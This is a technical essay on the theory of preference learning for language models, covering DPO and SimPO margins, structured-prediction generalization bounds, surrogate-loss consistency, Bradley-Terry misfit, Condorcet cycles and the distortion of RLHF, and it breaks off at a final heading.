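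Matching the average offset is a sensible control, but SimPO also scores responses differently from SA-DPO, and it was run with a $\beta$ below the range that Meng and colleagues recommend. Comparing SA-DPO with DPO plus a constant offset of 0.7 is a cleaner test of the varying offset.

Mohri and Zhong also measured how often a model's margin on test pairs exceeded a target. With Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 58.0 percent for DPO, 63.0 percent for SimPO and 72.3 percent for SA-DPO. They treat this rate as a proxy for the approximation gap, but the gap depends on the best that the class can do on each pair, while the rate describes one trained model and rises if all its correct margins grow. Margins can also change without a matching change in accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF with a growing share of swapped labels. The average margin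 fell steadily, but the accuracy of an 86-million-parameter model stayed above 61 percent until more than 30 percent of the labels were swapped.

The 58.5 percent win rate is the most direct evidence that SA-DPO improves generated text. Mohri and Zhong used prompts from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark of 80 two-turn questions, and had PairRM, a model trained to compare responses, pick the winner. If they made one comparison per question, the standard error would be about 5.5 points, so a lead of 8.5 points over an even split would be suggestive but not conclusive. The win rate also doesn't test the theorems, because they bound the share of misranked pairs and PairRM judged generated responses.

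## Do the generalization bounds of structured prediction apply to language models?

The guarantees in the last two sections depend on a model's expected loss on new pairs, but during training we measure only its loss on the training data. A generalization bound limits the gap between the two. The main bound from structured prediction formally covers language models too. Its version for linear scores would need far too many examples, though later proofs cut that number by dozens of orders of magnitude. The harder problem is that the bound uses a training loss over every possible output, which nobody can compute for a language model. Bounds for pairs avoid this problem, but they hold only for pairs like those in the training data.

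### A margin bound for scores with small parts

Cortes and colleagues divide all score differences by a positive number $\rho$, compute the structured hinge loss, and cap it at $M$, the largest possible task loss. Let $\widehat R_\rho(h)$ be the average of this capped loss over $m$ training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the examples, every scoring function $h$ in the class $\mathcal H$ satisfies

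$$R(h) \;\le\; \widehat R_\rho(h) + \frac{4\sqrt2}{\rho}\,\mathfrak R^G_m(\mathcal H) + M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

$R(h)$ is the expected task loss of the top-scoring output. The last term accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative, and it is small. With 10,000 examples, $M=1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it is 0.012.

The middle term contains the factor graph complexity $\mathfrak R^G_m(\mathcal H)$. A factor graph records how a score splits into a sum, $s(x,y)=\sum_f s_f(x,y_f)$, where each factor $f$ depends on only some positions of the output. In Taskar and colleagues' handwriting model, a factor covers two neighboring letters. The complexity measures how well the factor scores of the best-matching function in the class match random signs, averaged over many draws. Each draw assigns a sign to every combination of training input, factor and possible labeling of that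 factor. A class that can match random signs well can also fit accidental patterns in the training data.

For linear scores, with weights of norm at most $\Lambda$ and feature vectors of norm at most $r$ per factor, the middle term is at most

$$4\sqrt2\;\frac{\Lambda r}{\rho}\;|F|\,\sqrt{\frac dm},$$

where $|F|$ is the number of factors and $d$ the number of labelings per factor. An eight-letter word has seven pairs of neighboring letters, and each pair has $26^2 = 676$ labelings. If $\Lambda r = \rho$, the term falls to 1 at about 1.1 million words. Above 1 the bound is useless for a task loss between 0 and 1. If a single factor covered all eight letters, $d$ would be 209 billion and the same calculation would give 6.7 trillion words.

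### Scores that depend on the whole prefix

Because each term in a language model's score depends on all the tokens before it, the factor for the tenth token covers all ten tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that factor has $50{,}000^{10} \approx 10^{47}$ labelings. The general form of the bound replaces $|F|^2 d$ with $|F|$ times the total number of labelings over all factors. For a ten-token response, this product is about $10^{48}$. With the constant of 32, the middle term falls to 1 only after about $3\times10^{49}$ examples.

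This figure is due more to a loose proof than to a real need for data. The proof treats each labeling's score as a separate coordinate and measures changes in the scores by Euclidean length. But the structured hinge loss depends on a maximum, so it changes by at most $2/\rho$ times the largest change in any single score.

Cortes and colleagues were aware of the slack, and their appendix has a refined lemma that, they write, removes the number of labels from all their bounds. For each example and factor, the lemma replaces the sum over labelings with one selected labeling. If the selection were independent of the random signs, the bound for linear scores would contain no $d$. But the proof selects the labeling on which two particular functions differ most, and those functions depend on the signs. Given the selection, the signs are no longer fair coin flips, so the usual calculation for linear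 scores fails.

A construction confirms that no such bound is possible. Take $m$ examples and $2^m$ labels, one for each pattern of $m$ plus and minus signs, and assign the labels mutually orthogonal unit vectors. The feature vector of example $i$ with a given label is that label's unit vector if its pattern has a plus in position $i$, and zero otherwise. Whatever random signs are drawn for the examples, one label has exactly that pattern. Putting all the weight $\Lambda$ on its unit vector makes the top score $\Lambda$ on every example with a plus and 0 on every example with a minus. The product of sign and top score, averaged over the examples and the random draws, can therefore reach at least $\Lambda/2$, however large $m$ is. A bound without the number of labels would give at most $\sqrt2\,\Lambda/\sqrt m$, or $0.14\,\Lambda$ for 100 examples.

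The construction needs exponentially many labels, so it doesn't rule out a bound that depends on the logarithm of their number. Mustafa, Lei and colleagues (2021) proved such a bound for linear scores in *Fine-grained Generalization Analysis of Structured Output Prediction*, using the limit on how fast the loss can change. The natural logarithm of $50{,}000^{10}$ is only about 108. Even so, under the same settings as before, the middle term of their bound falls to 1 only at about a trillion examples, mostly because of a constant of 288 and further logarithms.

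They also bound the expected excess loss of one training method, which minimizes the loss plus a penalty on squared weights. If $w^*$ are the best weights and $\kappa$ is the largest norm of a full feature vector, the expected excess loss is at most $4\sqrt2\,\kappa\lVert w^*\rVert/(\rho\sqrt m)$, which does not depend on $d$. With $\kappa\lVert w^*\rVert=\rho$ and 3,200 examples, the bound is 0.1. This is consistent with the construction above, because a bound for every weight vector is a stronger requirement than a bound for one method. However, the usual proof of such results needs a convex loss, and the capped version of the structured hinge loss is not convex, although the structured hinge loss itself is.

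These improvements apply to a reward model that trains a linear last layer on top of a frozen language model. They don't automatically extend to training the whole network. *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2019) proved a bound for general functions with $K$ outputs that grows with $\sqrt K$, and showed that it cannot be improved, up to logarithmic factors. The logarithmic bound relies on all outputs sharing one set of weights.

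Lower bounds do not suggest that the number of outputs is itself the problem. *Minimax bounds for structured prediction* (Bello, Ghoshal and Honorio, 2019) studies outputs made of binary labels, with factors of one or two labels. It proves that every learning method, on some data, makes at least $\frac{1}{81}\sqrt{(D-1)/m}$ more label errors per example than the best predictor. Here $D$ is the largest number of inputs on which the model class can produce every combination of two labels, which measures how flexible the scoring functions are. The number of possible outputs does not appear in the formula.

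The first term of the bound is a more basic obstacle for language models, because computing $\widehat R_\rho(h)$ requires finding the worst violation over all outputs for every training example. The maximum over a few sampled responses may be smaller than the true maximum, but never larger, so the inequality may fail if the sampled maximum is used instead.

### Bounds for pairs

If the error of interest is misranking a pair, the loss depends on one score difference, and the theory of binary classification applies without any sum over outputs. Chittepu and colleagues prove such a bound for linear rewards with a different offset $\gamma_i>0$ for each pair. Let $\psi_i$ be the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, with norm at most $r$, and let $\widehat{\mathcal L}(w)$ be the average logistic loss with the offsets. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all weights of norm at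 most $\Lambda$ satisfy

$$\Pr(w\cdot\psi\le0)\;\le\;\frac{\widehat{\mathcal L}(w)}{\log2}+\frac{2\Lambda r}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1{\gamma_i^2}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Larger offsets shrink the second term and raise the first. With $\Lambda r=10$, 10,000 pairs and all offsets equal to 1, the second term is 0.20. Changing the offset of a single pair to 0.01 raises it to 0.28, so a few very weak preferences can make the bound much looser.

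Chittepu and colleagues offer the theorem only as intuition for their method, DPO-PoP, because the method violates the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires independent pairs with fixed, positive offsets, but DPO-PoP uses the same preference in several comparisons, and its offsets change during training and can be zero.

Even as intuition, the theorem explains less than they suggest. They use it to explain why random comparisons led to better text than their alternative scheme, which includes more weak preferences. With Llama-3.2-3B, random comparisons had a win rate of 62.4 percent against plain DPO, and the alternative had 57.8 percent. But the theorem concerns accuracy on pairs drawn the same way as the training pairs, and there the alternative did better, with 80.0 percent against 71.1 percent for random comparisons. They say the effect shows up more strongly on data unlike the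 training set, but the theorem gives no guarantee for such data.

An earlier approach followed the training process itself. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, later retitled *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, tracked how each pair's margin $r_j$ changes under gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

$$\frac{dr_j}{dt}\;\propto\;\sum_i\sigma(-r_i)\,\big[(\mathbf y_{w,j}-\mathbf y_{l,j})\cdot(\mathbf y_{w,i}-\mathbf y_{l,i})\big]\,\big[g(x_j)\cdot g(x_i)\big].$$

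Here $g(x)$ is the model's final internal state for prompt $x$, and $\mathbf y_w$ and $\mathbf y_l$ are vectors that mark the preferred and rejected tokens. Training on pair $i$ raises the margin of pair $j$ if the prompts have similar internal states and the pairs share a preference. A new pair follows the same equation, so its margin rises along with those of similar training pairs.

To turn this into a guarantee, Im and Li assume that responses are one token long and that only the last layer is trained. They also assume that the internal states form tight Gaussian clusters, two for each of $K$ concepts such as risk aversion, and that all prompts in a cluster have the same preferred token. Suppose each cluster has $Q$ examples. Under a few further conditions, with high probability, there is an early point in training at which the share of new pairs that the model misranks is at most $2KQ^2e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$.

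For one concept, this simplified bound drops below 1 only at about 6 billion examples per cluster. The theorem also requires clusters with a standard deviation of at most $1/(4\sqrt Q)$. At that number of examples, this is about three millionths of the distance from a cluster's center to the shared center, so almost any method could tell the clusters apart. Im and Li give a tighter bound in their appendix. One of their qualitative predictions, that margins grow more slowly when the data mixes more concepts, held up when they trained all the weights of Llama 2.

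Wills and colleagues later proved a bound for deep networks without assuming clusters or one-token responses. Their scores come from a network with depth and width set by $L_0$ and $N_0$, clipped to the range from $-B$ to $B$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the excess logistic loss over all functions is at most

$$C\,(L_0N_0)^{-4a/k}+\tfrac1{24}\,\mathcal I+8\,\mathfrak R_n+2\log(1+e^{2B})\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

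The calibration inequality then converts this into a limit on the shortfall in accuracy. The four terms have different remedies:

- The first measures how well the network can approximate the ideal score, where $k$ is the number of input dimensions and $a\le1$ describes how smooth that score is. With $k=1{,}000$ and $a=1$, halving this term requires multiplying $L_0N_0$ by $2^{250}$.
- The second comes from the triangle-curl, the misfit between preferences and scores. Suppose three responses are equally common and judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 70 to 30. The term is then 0.06, and neither more data nor a larger network reduces it.
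- The third is the ordinary complexity of the network class, which usually falls with more pairs and rises with network size.
- The fourth is sampling error. With $B=5$, 100,000 pairs and 95 percent confidence, it is 0.086, which alone allows a shortfall of 41 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 470 million pairs.

The theorem assumes that pairs are independent, that both responses are drawn from the same distribution, that the ideal score varies smoothly with the input, and that preferences are never unanimous. If training does not reach the lowest possible training loss, the remaining gap is added to the bound. The theorem is the most general of the three results and describes what limits accuracy, but its guarantee is very weak with realistic numbers.

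### A margin needs a scale

Doubling the scores, $\Lambda$, and $\rho$ together leaves every term in the bound of Cortes and colleagues unchanged. A margin of 10 is therefore no better than a margin of 5 if the increase comes from doubling the model's weights. For linear scores, the meaningful quantity is the normalized margin, $w\cdot\psi/\lVert w\rVert$, which doesn't depend on the length of the weight vector. Reported DPO margins have a similar problem because they also scale with $\beta$.

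Logits are unbounded, so training can keep reducing the loss by scaling them up. The consequences are well understood for linear scores. If some weight vector ranks every training pair correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the weights grow without limit, while their direction approaches the one with the largest normalized margin on the worst pair. A support vector machine finds the same direction when it can meet every margin condition. Theorists call this tendency the implicit bias of gradient descent because the loss contains no explicit term for it.

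Offsets therefore lose their influence in the long run. When the margin on a pair is large, an offset acts like a fixed shift of that margin. A shift of 2 matters when margins are around 5 but hardly matters when they are around 500. The final direction is the same with or without offsets, as long as they are finite.

In practice, training stops far from that limit. The weights grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so raising a margin from 10 to 20 takes about $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ times as many steps. Preference training usually lasts a few passes over the data, so the offset, the learning rate and the stopping point still affect the result. Contradictory labels can also keep the best margins finite, in which case the argument about the limit doesn't apply.

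Normalizing is harder for a language model. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles the logits, but many models rescale the internal states between layers, so doubling the weights of an earlier layer may change nothing. This makes a single norm over all the weights a poor measure of how large the scores can get.

### From training pairs to generated responses

All the pairwise bounds above limit the share of misranked pairs among pairs drawn from the same distribution as the training pairs. But preference training changes which responses the model produces. Suppose training makes no response more than $C$ times as likely as it was in the distribution the training responses came from. If one response in a comparison comes from the new model and the other from the old distribution, the error can grow by a factor of up to $C$. With an original error of 5 percent and $C=20$, the bound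 rises to 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. If both responses come from the new model, the factor can be as large as $C^2=400$, so the original error must be below 0.25 percent to keep the bound below 100 percent.

A factor of 20 is modest. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ideal model for the objective behind DPO can make a response up to $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference model does, which is about 20 times for $\beta=1/3$ and 22,000 times for $\beta=0.1$. With $\beta=0.1$, a DPO loss of 0.1 on a pair requires the log-ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's to rise by 22.5. If the preferred response accounts for 13 percent of that rise, it becomes 20 times as likely.

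The largest factor can be pessimistic, since it may apply only to rare responses. Let $W$ be the factor for a response drawn from the old distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error with one new response is at most $\sqrt{\mathbb E[W^2]\times\text{old error}}$. If $\mathbb E[W^2]=4$ and the old error is 5 percent, the new error is at most 45 percent, even if some responses have become 20 times as likely.

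Theorists call the match between the training responses and those that matter later coverage. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, studied its effect on the reward that a trained model earns, which is closer to the real goal than accuracy on pairs. They assume a finite set of prompts and responses, Bradley–Terry preferences, rewards linear in $d_R$ features, and models whose log-probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features up to a constant. If $\mathrm{KL}^*$ is the divergence of the best possible model from the reference model, the loss in average reward is of the order

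$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}^*+\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\;\text{ for RLHF},\qquad \beta\,\mathrm{KL}^*+\frac{d_P}{\beta n}\;\text{ for DPO}.$$

Coverage affects the bound through the first term. If the reference model assigns the best response a probability of one in a million, $\mathrm{KL}^*$ is 13.8. With $\beta=0.1$, the first term is then about 1.4, which is more than the range of rewards. Lowering $\beta$ reduces the first term but raises the second term for DPO. With $d_P=1{,}000$, reducing both terms to 0.1 requires a $\beta$ of about 0.007 and 1.4 million pairs, ignoring constants.

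These rates also omit coefficients that depend on how well the training pairs cover each direction in feature space. For the reward model, the coefficient is roughly one over the square root of the smallest mean squared feature difference in any direction. If that smallest value is 0.25, the coefficient is 2. If it is 0.0001, because the pairs hardly ever differ in some respect such as the dose of a drug, the coefficient is 100. Adding more pairs of the same kind does not lower the coefficient.

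When the true rewards are not linear in the features, Nika and colleagues find that RLHF has a constant extra error, while DPO's extra error is $\beta$ times the divergence between the best available model and the ideal one. They conclude that tuning $\beta$ controls DPO's extra error. However, the ideal model becomes more extreme as $\beta$ falls, so the divergence can grow as fast as $\beta$ shrinks. Substituting the formula for the ideal model shows that the product of $\beta$ and the divergence equals the best available model's shortfall on the regularized objective, which need not approach zero. This fits the example by Gopalan and colleagues, in which DPO lowered the average reward even with unlimited data.

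Without shared features, DPO has no information about responses missing from its data. Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and D probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent, and the data only compare A with B. A model with probabilities of 72, 8 and 20 percent has the same DPO loss as one with 9, 1 and 90 percent, because A is nine times as likely as B in both. If D is a harmful answer, the second model is far worse. The penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback distinguishes the two models, since it depends on all the responses a model can generate. The divergence from the reference model is 0.29 for the first and 1.18 for the second. New pairs sampled from the second model during training would also reveal the problem, because nine in ten of its responses would be D.

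## Do correct pairwise comparisons identify the best response?

The guarantees so far concern pairs, but a user receives a single response. In structured prediction, the usual margin loss can fail to pick the best output even with unlimited data and a model that can represent any scores. Pairwise losses avoid this failure, but the model gives each response one score, and judges' preferences may not fit any set of scores. The top-scoring response can then lose a majority vote against another response, or serve the judges badly on average.

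### A margin loss that ends in a tie

Suppose an input has three possible outputs, which are correct with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and every mistake has a task loss of 1. The best choice is the first output, which is wrong 60 percent of the time. If all three scores are equal, the structured hinge loss is 1 whichever output is correct. If the first output leads the others by 1, the loss is 0 when that output is correct and 2 when it isn't, so the average is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The average loss is lowest when the scores are tied, and tied scores don't show which output is most likely to be correct.

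More generally, let $p$ be the probability of the first output and $t$ its lead, between 0 and 1. The expected loss is

$$p\,(1-t) + (1-p)(1+t) = 1 + (1-2p)\,t,$$

so a lead lowers the loss only if $p$ is above one half. Theorists call this the dominant-label condition. It holds almost automatically with two outputs, since one of them always has a probability of at least one half. According to Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2020), in *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks*, it essentially always fails in structured prediction, because the probability spreads over so many outputs. Open-ended requests to a language model are an extreme case.

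Requiring larger margins does not help. Multiplying every required margin by ten raises the loss to 10 for the tie and 12 for the corresponding lead, so the tie still has the lower loss.

Whether the loss is consistent also depends on the task loss. Nowak-Vila and colleagues proved that, with more than two outputs, consistency requires the task loss $L$ to be a distance. It also requires that, for any three outputs, some output $z$ lies on a shortest path between each pair, so that $L(y,y') = L(y,z) + L(z,y')$ for every pair $y, y'$ of the three. The 0-1 loss fails because $z$ would have to be half a unit from all three outputs, and the loss can only be 0 or 1. The share of wrong tokens in a text fails too, because each position has a 0-1 loss over thousands of possible tokens.

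They also proved that the loss is consistent if the task loss is a distance along the branches of a tree. Star ratings are a simple example if the task loss is the difference in stars. If one, two and three stars have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the best prediction is the median, two stars. The structured hinge loss is 1.7 when all scores are equal and 1.4 when the score for two stars is 1 higher than the others, so minimizing it gives the right answer in this case. For any other distance, the dominant-label condition is enough for consistency.

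### Repairing the loss

The structured hinge loss considers the worst case over all outputs, or equivalently over all probability distributions $q$ on outputs. The restricted-max-margin loss of Nowak-Vila and colleagues considers only the set $\Delta(y)$ of distributions under which the correct output $y$ would be the best prediction:

$$\max_{q \in \Delta(y)} \sum_{y'} q_{y'}\big[L(y',y) + s(x,y')\big] - s(x,y).$$

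In the example with three outputs and 0-1 loss, this excludes any distribution that gives $y$ less than a third of the probability. The loss is now 0.67 for the tie and 0.60 for the lead of 1, so the most likely output gets the highest score. The repaired loss is consistent whenever the original is, and whenever the best prediction always has a positive probability of being correct. Squared error violates the second condition because if the answer is 1 or 3 with equal probability, the best guess is 2, which is never correct.

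The max-min-margin loss is consistent for every task loss. It replaces $L(y',y)$ in the sum with $L(z,y')$, takes the minimum over all predictions $z$, and then takes the maximum over all distributions $q$. In the example, it also gives 0.67 and 0.60. It is harder to compute. The computation is feasible for label sequences and rankings, but for language models it has the same obstacle as loss-augmented inference.

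Smooth losses are another solution. Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2019), in *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates*, showed that log-likelihood training is consistent if the task loss is then used to choose the output. Suppose the two outputs with probability 0.3 are paraphrases of each other, so that confusing them has a task loss of only 0.1. The likeliest output, with probability 0.4, has an expected task loss of 0.6, but each paraphrase has 0.4 + 0.03 = 0.43. Comparing expected losses under the learned probabilities therefore selects a paraphrase, while picking the top-scoring output would give the wrong answer.

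### How close to the minimum training must come

Consistency describes what happens at the exact minimum of the surrogate risk. In *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017) asked how close training has to come to that minimum. Their calibration function $H(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest excess surrogate risk at which a model's excess task loss can still be $\varepsilon$ or more. When $H(\varepsilon)$ is large, training can stop early.

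They computed it for a quadratic surrogate, which fits each output's score to minus its task loss. With $k$ possible outputs, the 0-1 loss gives

$$H(\varepsilon) = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4k}.$$

Suppose each output consists of $T$ binary labels, the task loss is the share of wrong labels, and the score is a sum of one term per label. To guarantee an excess task loss below $\varepsilon$, training must then bring the surrogate within $\varepsilon^2/(8T)$ of its minimum. For thirty labels, which have about a billion combinations, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 0.00004. With the 0-1 loss as the task loss, the surrogate must be within $2\times10^{-12}$ of its minimum for the same guarantee.

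Both the task loss and the form of the scores matter. If each of the billion scores can be any number, the share of wrong labels becomes about as hard as the 0-1 loss. Multiplying the surrogate by $k$ makes its calibration function look better, but it also makes the gradients larger and noisier. Osokin and colleagues account for this in a bound on the number of training examples. With other constants fixed, the bound grows like $k^4$ for the 0-1 loss and like $T^8$ for the share of wrong labels.

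An inconsistent loss can therefore be the better choice. Suppose the task loss is 1 for an answer with the wrong meaning and 0.1 for one with the right meaning in the wrong words. If the scores depend only on meaning, the surrogate cannot guarantee an excess task loss below 0.05, and the wording may add up to another 0.1 because the scores do not distinguish between texts with the same meaning. But beyond that level, the required accuracy depends on the number of meanings instead of the number of texts.

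The calibration inequality for pairs does not involve the number of responses, but that number matters when the goal is to identify the single best response. Among 1,000 responses there are 499,500 pairs, and a model that misranks only 999 of them, or 0.2 percent, can rank the best response last. Even one misranked pair can put the second-best response on top. If judges split 70 to 30 on that pair, the mistake adds at least 0.082 to its excess loss. To rule out such a mistake, the average excess loss over all pairs would have to be below $1.6\times10^{-7}$.

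### One score for all comparisons

A pairwise loss avoids the tie because each comparison has only two outcomes. If judges choose between the outputs from the first example in proportion to their probabilities, 0.4 and 0.3, the likelier one wins about 57 percent of the time. The logistic loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of $\log(4/3) \approx 0.29$, which is positive and so ranks the likelier output higher.

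Even if every pairwise comparison is correct, together they may not identify a best response. Suppose a third of the judges rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox. No scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a set of preferences exactly when they are transitive, meaning they contain no such cycle.

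The Bradley–Terry model requires more than transitivity. If 70 percent prefer A to B and 70 percent prefer B to C, each margin must be 0.85. The margin between A and C must then be 1.69, which implies that 84 percent prefer A to C. If only 70 percent prefer A to C, no scores fit all three pairs. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit predicts 64 percent for each of the first two pairs and 76 percent for A over C, so it ranks the responses correctly even though its probabilities are wrong.

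Wills and colleagues measure this misfit with the triangle-curl. Let $f^*(y,y')$ be the log-odds that a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ for a given prompt. The curl of three responses is the sum around the triangle,

$$f^*(y_1,y_2) + f^*(y_2,y_3) + f^*(y_3,y_1),$$

which is zero if the log-odds are differences of scores, because every score then appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The triangle-curl $\mathcal I$ is the average squared curl over prompts and independently drawn triples of responses. It is zero exactly when Bradley–Terry holds. For a model that can represent any scores, the lowest achievable excess logistic loss over all functions lies between two multiples of it:

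$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\mathcal I \;\le\; \text{lowest excess loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal I.$$

The lower bound requires the true and predicted probabilities to lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$.

Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each winner has log-odds of 1, or a 73 percent majority, and responses are drawn uniformly and independently. Three draws are all different with probability $6/27 = 2/9$. The curl is 3 or −3 in that case and zero otherwise, so $\mathcal I = 9 \times 2/9 = 2$. The upper bound is $2/24 \approx 0.083$. By symmetry, the best scores are all equal, so they predict 50 percent on every pair. The excess loss is then 0.111 when the two responses differ. Two draws differ two thirds of the time, so the actual excess loss over all pairs is 0.074. The lower bound is close to 0.024 with the largest permissible $\delta$. *The Representation-Rationalizability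 Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) derives a similar lower bound, which gives 0.022 here.

The scores that minimize the logistic loss in this example do not maximize ranking accuracy. They tie the three responses, so the model agrees with 50 percent of judgments on pairs of different responses, if ties count as half. The order A, B, C matches the majority on two of the three pairs and agrees with 58 percent of these judgments. The logistic loss is therefore not consistent with pairwise accuracy among models that must use scores, although it is consistent among all functions.

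The triangle-curl is hard to measure because estimating log-odds requires many judgments of the same pair. Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimator to future work.

### What the fitted scores represent

When no scores fit the preferences exactly, the result of training depends on how often each pair is compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. In a simulation, they altered the preferences so that no scores fit them exactly but the closest scores stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, training recovered those scores about equally well from the original and altered preferences, but the average error in the predicted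 probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones.

The weighting can even determine which response ranks first. If a dataset never compares C with A, scores of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C fit the rest of the cycle perfectly, and A ranks first. If it never compares A with B, B ranks first. In both cases the excess loss on the data is zero, so a perfect fit to a sparse set of comparisons is no evidence that the preferences are free of cycles.

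Some ways of collecting data make Bradley–Terry true by design. Suppose a dataset draws its preferred responses from one source with distribution $p_+$ and its negative responses from another with distribution $p_-$, independently for each prompt. Pukdee and colleagues showed that the score

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

then fits every comparison exactly. This score measures how typical a response is of the better source, so it reflects quality only as far as the difference between the sources does. If someone instead creates each preferred response by editing the negative one, the two are not independent and Bradley–Terry may fail.

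When many judges contribute and every response faces opponents from the same distribution, the fitted scores rank responses by how often they beat a random opponent. This is because each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual win rate at the minimum of the logistic loss, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents. Voting theorists call this win rate the Borda score, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) build their analysis in *Distortion of AI Alignment* on this equivalence.

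The Borda winner can differ from a response that beats all the others. Suppose 55 percent of judges prefer A to B, 55 percent prefer A to C, and 90 percent prefer B to C. A wins both of its comparisons, and the preferences contain no cycle. But A's average win rate is 55 percent, while B's is (45 + 90)/2 = 67.5 percent, so B is the Borda winner. The fitted scores are about 1.16 for B, 0.80 for A and 0 for C, so the model predicts that 59 percent prefer B to A. More data of the same kind would not correct this prediction.

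### When judges want different things

B may nevertheless deserve to win, since a majority vote ignores how much each judge gains. Gölz and colleagues therefore use average utility as the standard. In their model, each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. The sensitivity of these choices, their $\beta$, is written $b$ here to distinguish it from DPO's $\beta$. With $b=5$, a user picks a response of utility 1 over one of utility 0 in 99.3 percent of cases. The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

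Some distortion is unavoidable if each user judges only one pair. Suppose 2.5 percent of users have utility 1 for response A and 0 for every other response, while the rest have utility 0 for A and 0.01 for the others. With $b=5$, the few users who strongly prefer A offset the many who slightly prefer something else, and every pair splits about 50 to 50. A's average utility is 0.025 and the others' is about 0.010. The verdicts contain nothing that would single out A. With many responses, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of any method is at least

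$$\frac b2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}},$$

which is 2.5 for $b=5$. If nothing ties the model to a reference model, the distortion of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is at most the square of this value, or 6.4. The same holds for DPO, because the two are equivalent when the model can represent any distribution.

A reference model can make matters much worse. Let $b=10$ and suppose nearly all users have utilities of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. One user in 5,000 has utility 1 for B and 0 for A and C. Almost all comparisons are against C. A wins 0.022 percent of its comparisons with C, and B wins 0.025 percent because the rare user reliably picks B. The fitted scores therefore rank B above A. If the reference model almost never produces C, training can only shift probability between A and B, and it favors B. B's average utility is 0.0002, and A's is about 500 times as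 large. Gölz and colleagues prove that this ratio can grow exponentially with $b$.

In direct comparisons, 73 percent of users would choose A over B, but such comparisons were too rare to influence the scores. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, uses the win rates directly. It looks for a distribution over responses that wins at least half the time on average against any other distribution equally close to the reference model. Here it would choose A if the data contained enough comparisons of A and B to estimate their win rate. In the symmetric cycle without a reference model, it would produce each response a third of the time. The distortion of Nash learning never exceeds the unavoidable value above.

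### Limits of the representation and of the model

A reward model may also fail to distinguish between responses. Dong and colleagues split its excess loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from responses that the model's internal representation merges into groups. The agreement cost arises when no single score can fit all the preferences among those groups.

In their example, each response in a cycle beats the next with a two-thirds majority. If the representation merges the first and third responses, the second beats one of them and loses to the other, so the averaged preference is 50 to 50. Equal scores fit this perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and the entire excess loss, 0.038, is embedding loss. If the representation separates all three, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.038.

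Dong and colleagues observed the same shift with synthetic data and with human preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As the representation grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement loss rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. They conclude that richer representations can hurt. But if each representation keeps all the distinctions of the smaller ones, as they assume, it also allows all the scores that the smaller ones allowed. So unless one also restricts the scores, the lowest achievable total loss cannot rise, and a higher total must have another cause, such as incomplete optimization.

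DPO can fail even when Bradley–Terry holds. In a one-parameter example by Gopalan and colleagues, frequent comparisons of B with C made A, the best response, the least likely. The reference model gave each response a third of the probability, so the failure did not require any response to start out unlikely. RLHF with an accurate reward model would not have lowered the average reward, because it optimizes that reward directly.

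The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds a free number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each training response. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the model cannot represent, and a penalty keeps them from absorbing the rest. In the example, raising the parameter $\theta$ raises the log-probability of B and lowers that of A at the same rate, and the penalty forces A and B to have the same $\delta$. The two $\delta$ values cancel when A is compared with B, so that comparison alone determines $\theta$. A's reward is 1 higher than B's, which requires $-2\beta\theta = 1$, so $\theta$ is negative and A becomes the most likely response. C's $\delta$ accounts for the comparisons with C.

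Gopalan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The model answered 25.4 percent correctly before training, 27.1 percent after DPO and 39.3 percent after AuxDPO. AuxDPO changes the training in several ways, so we can't tell from this gain how much of DPO's error came from misspecification.

### What an offset can change

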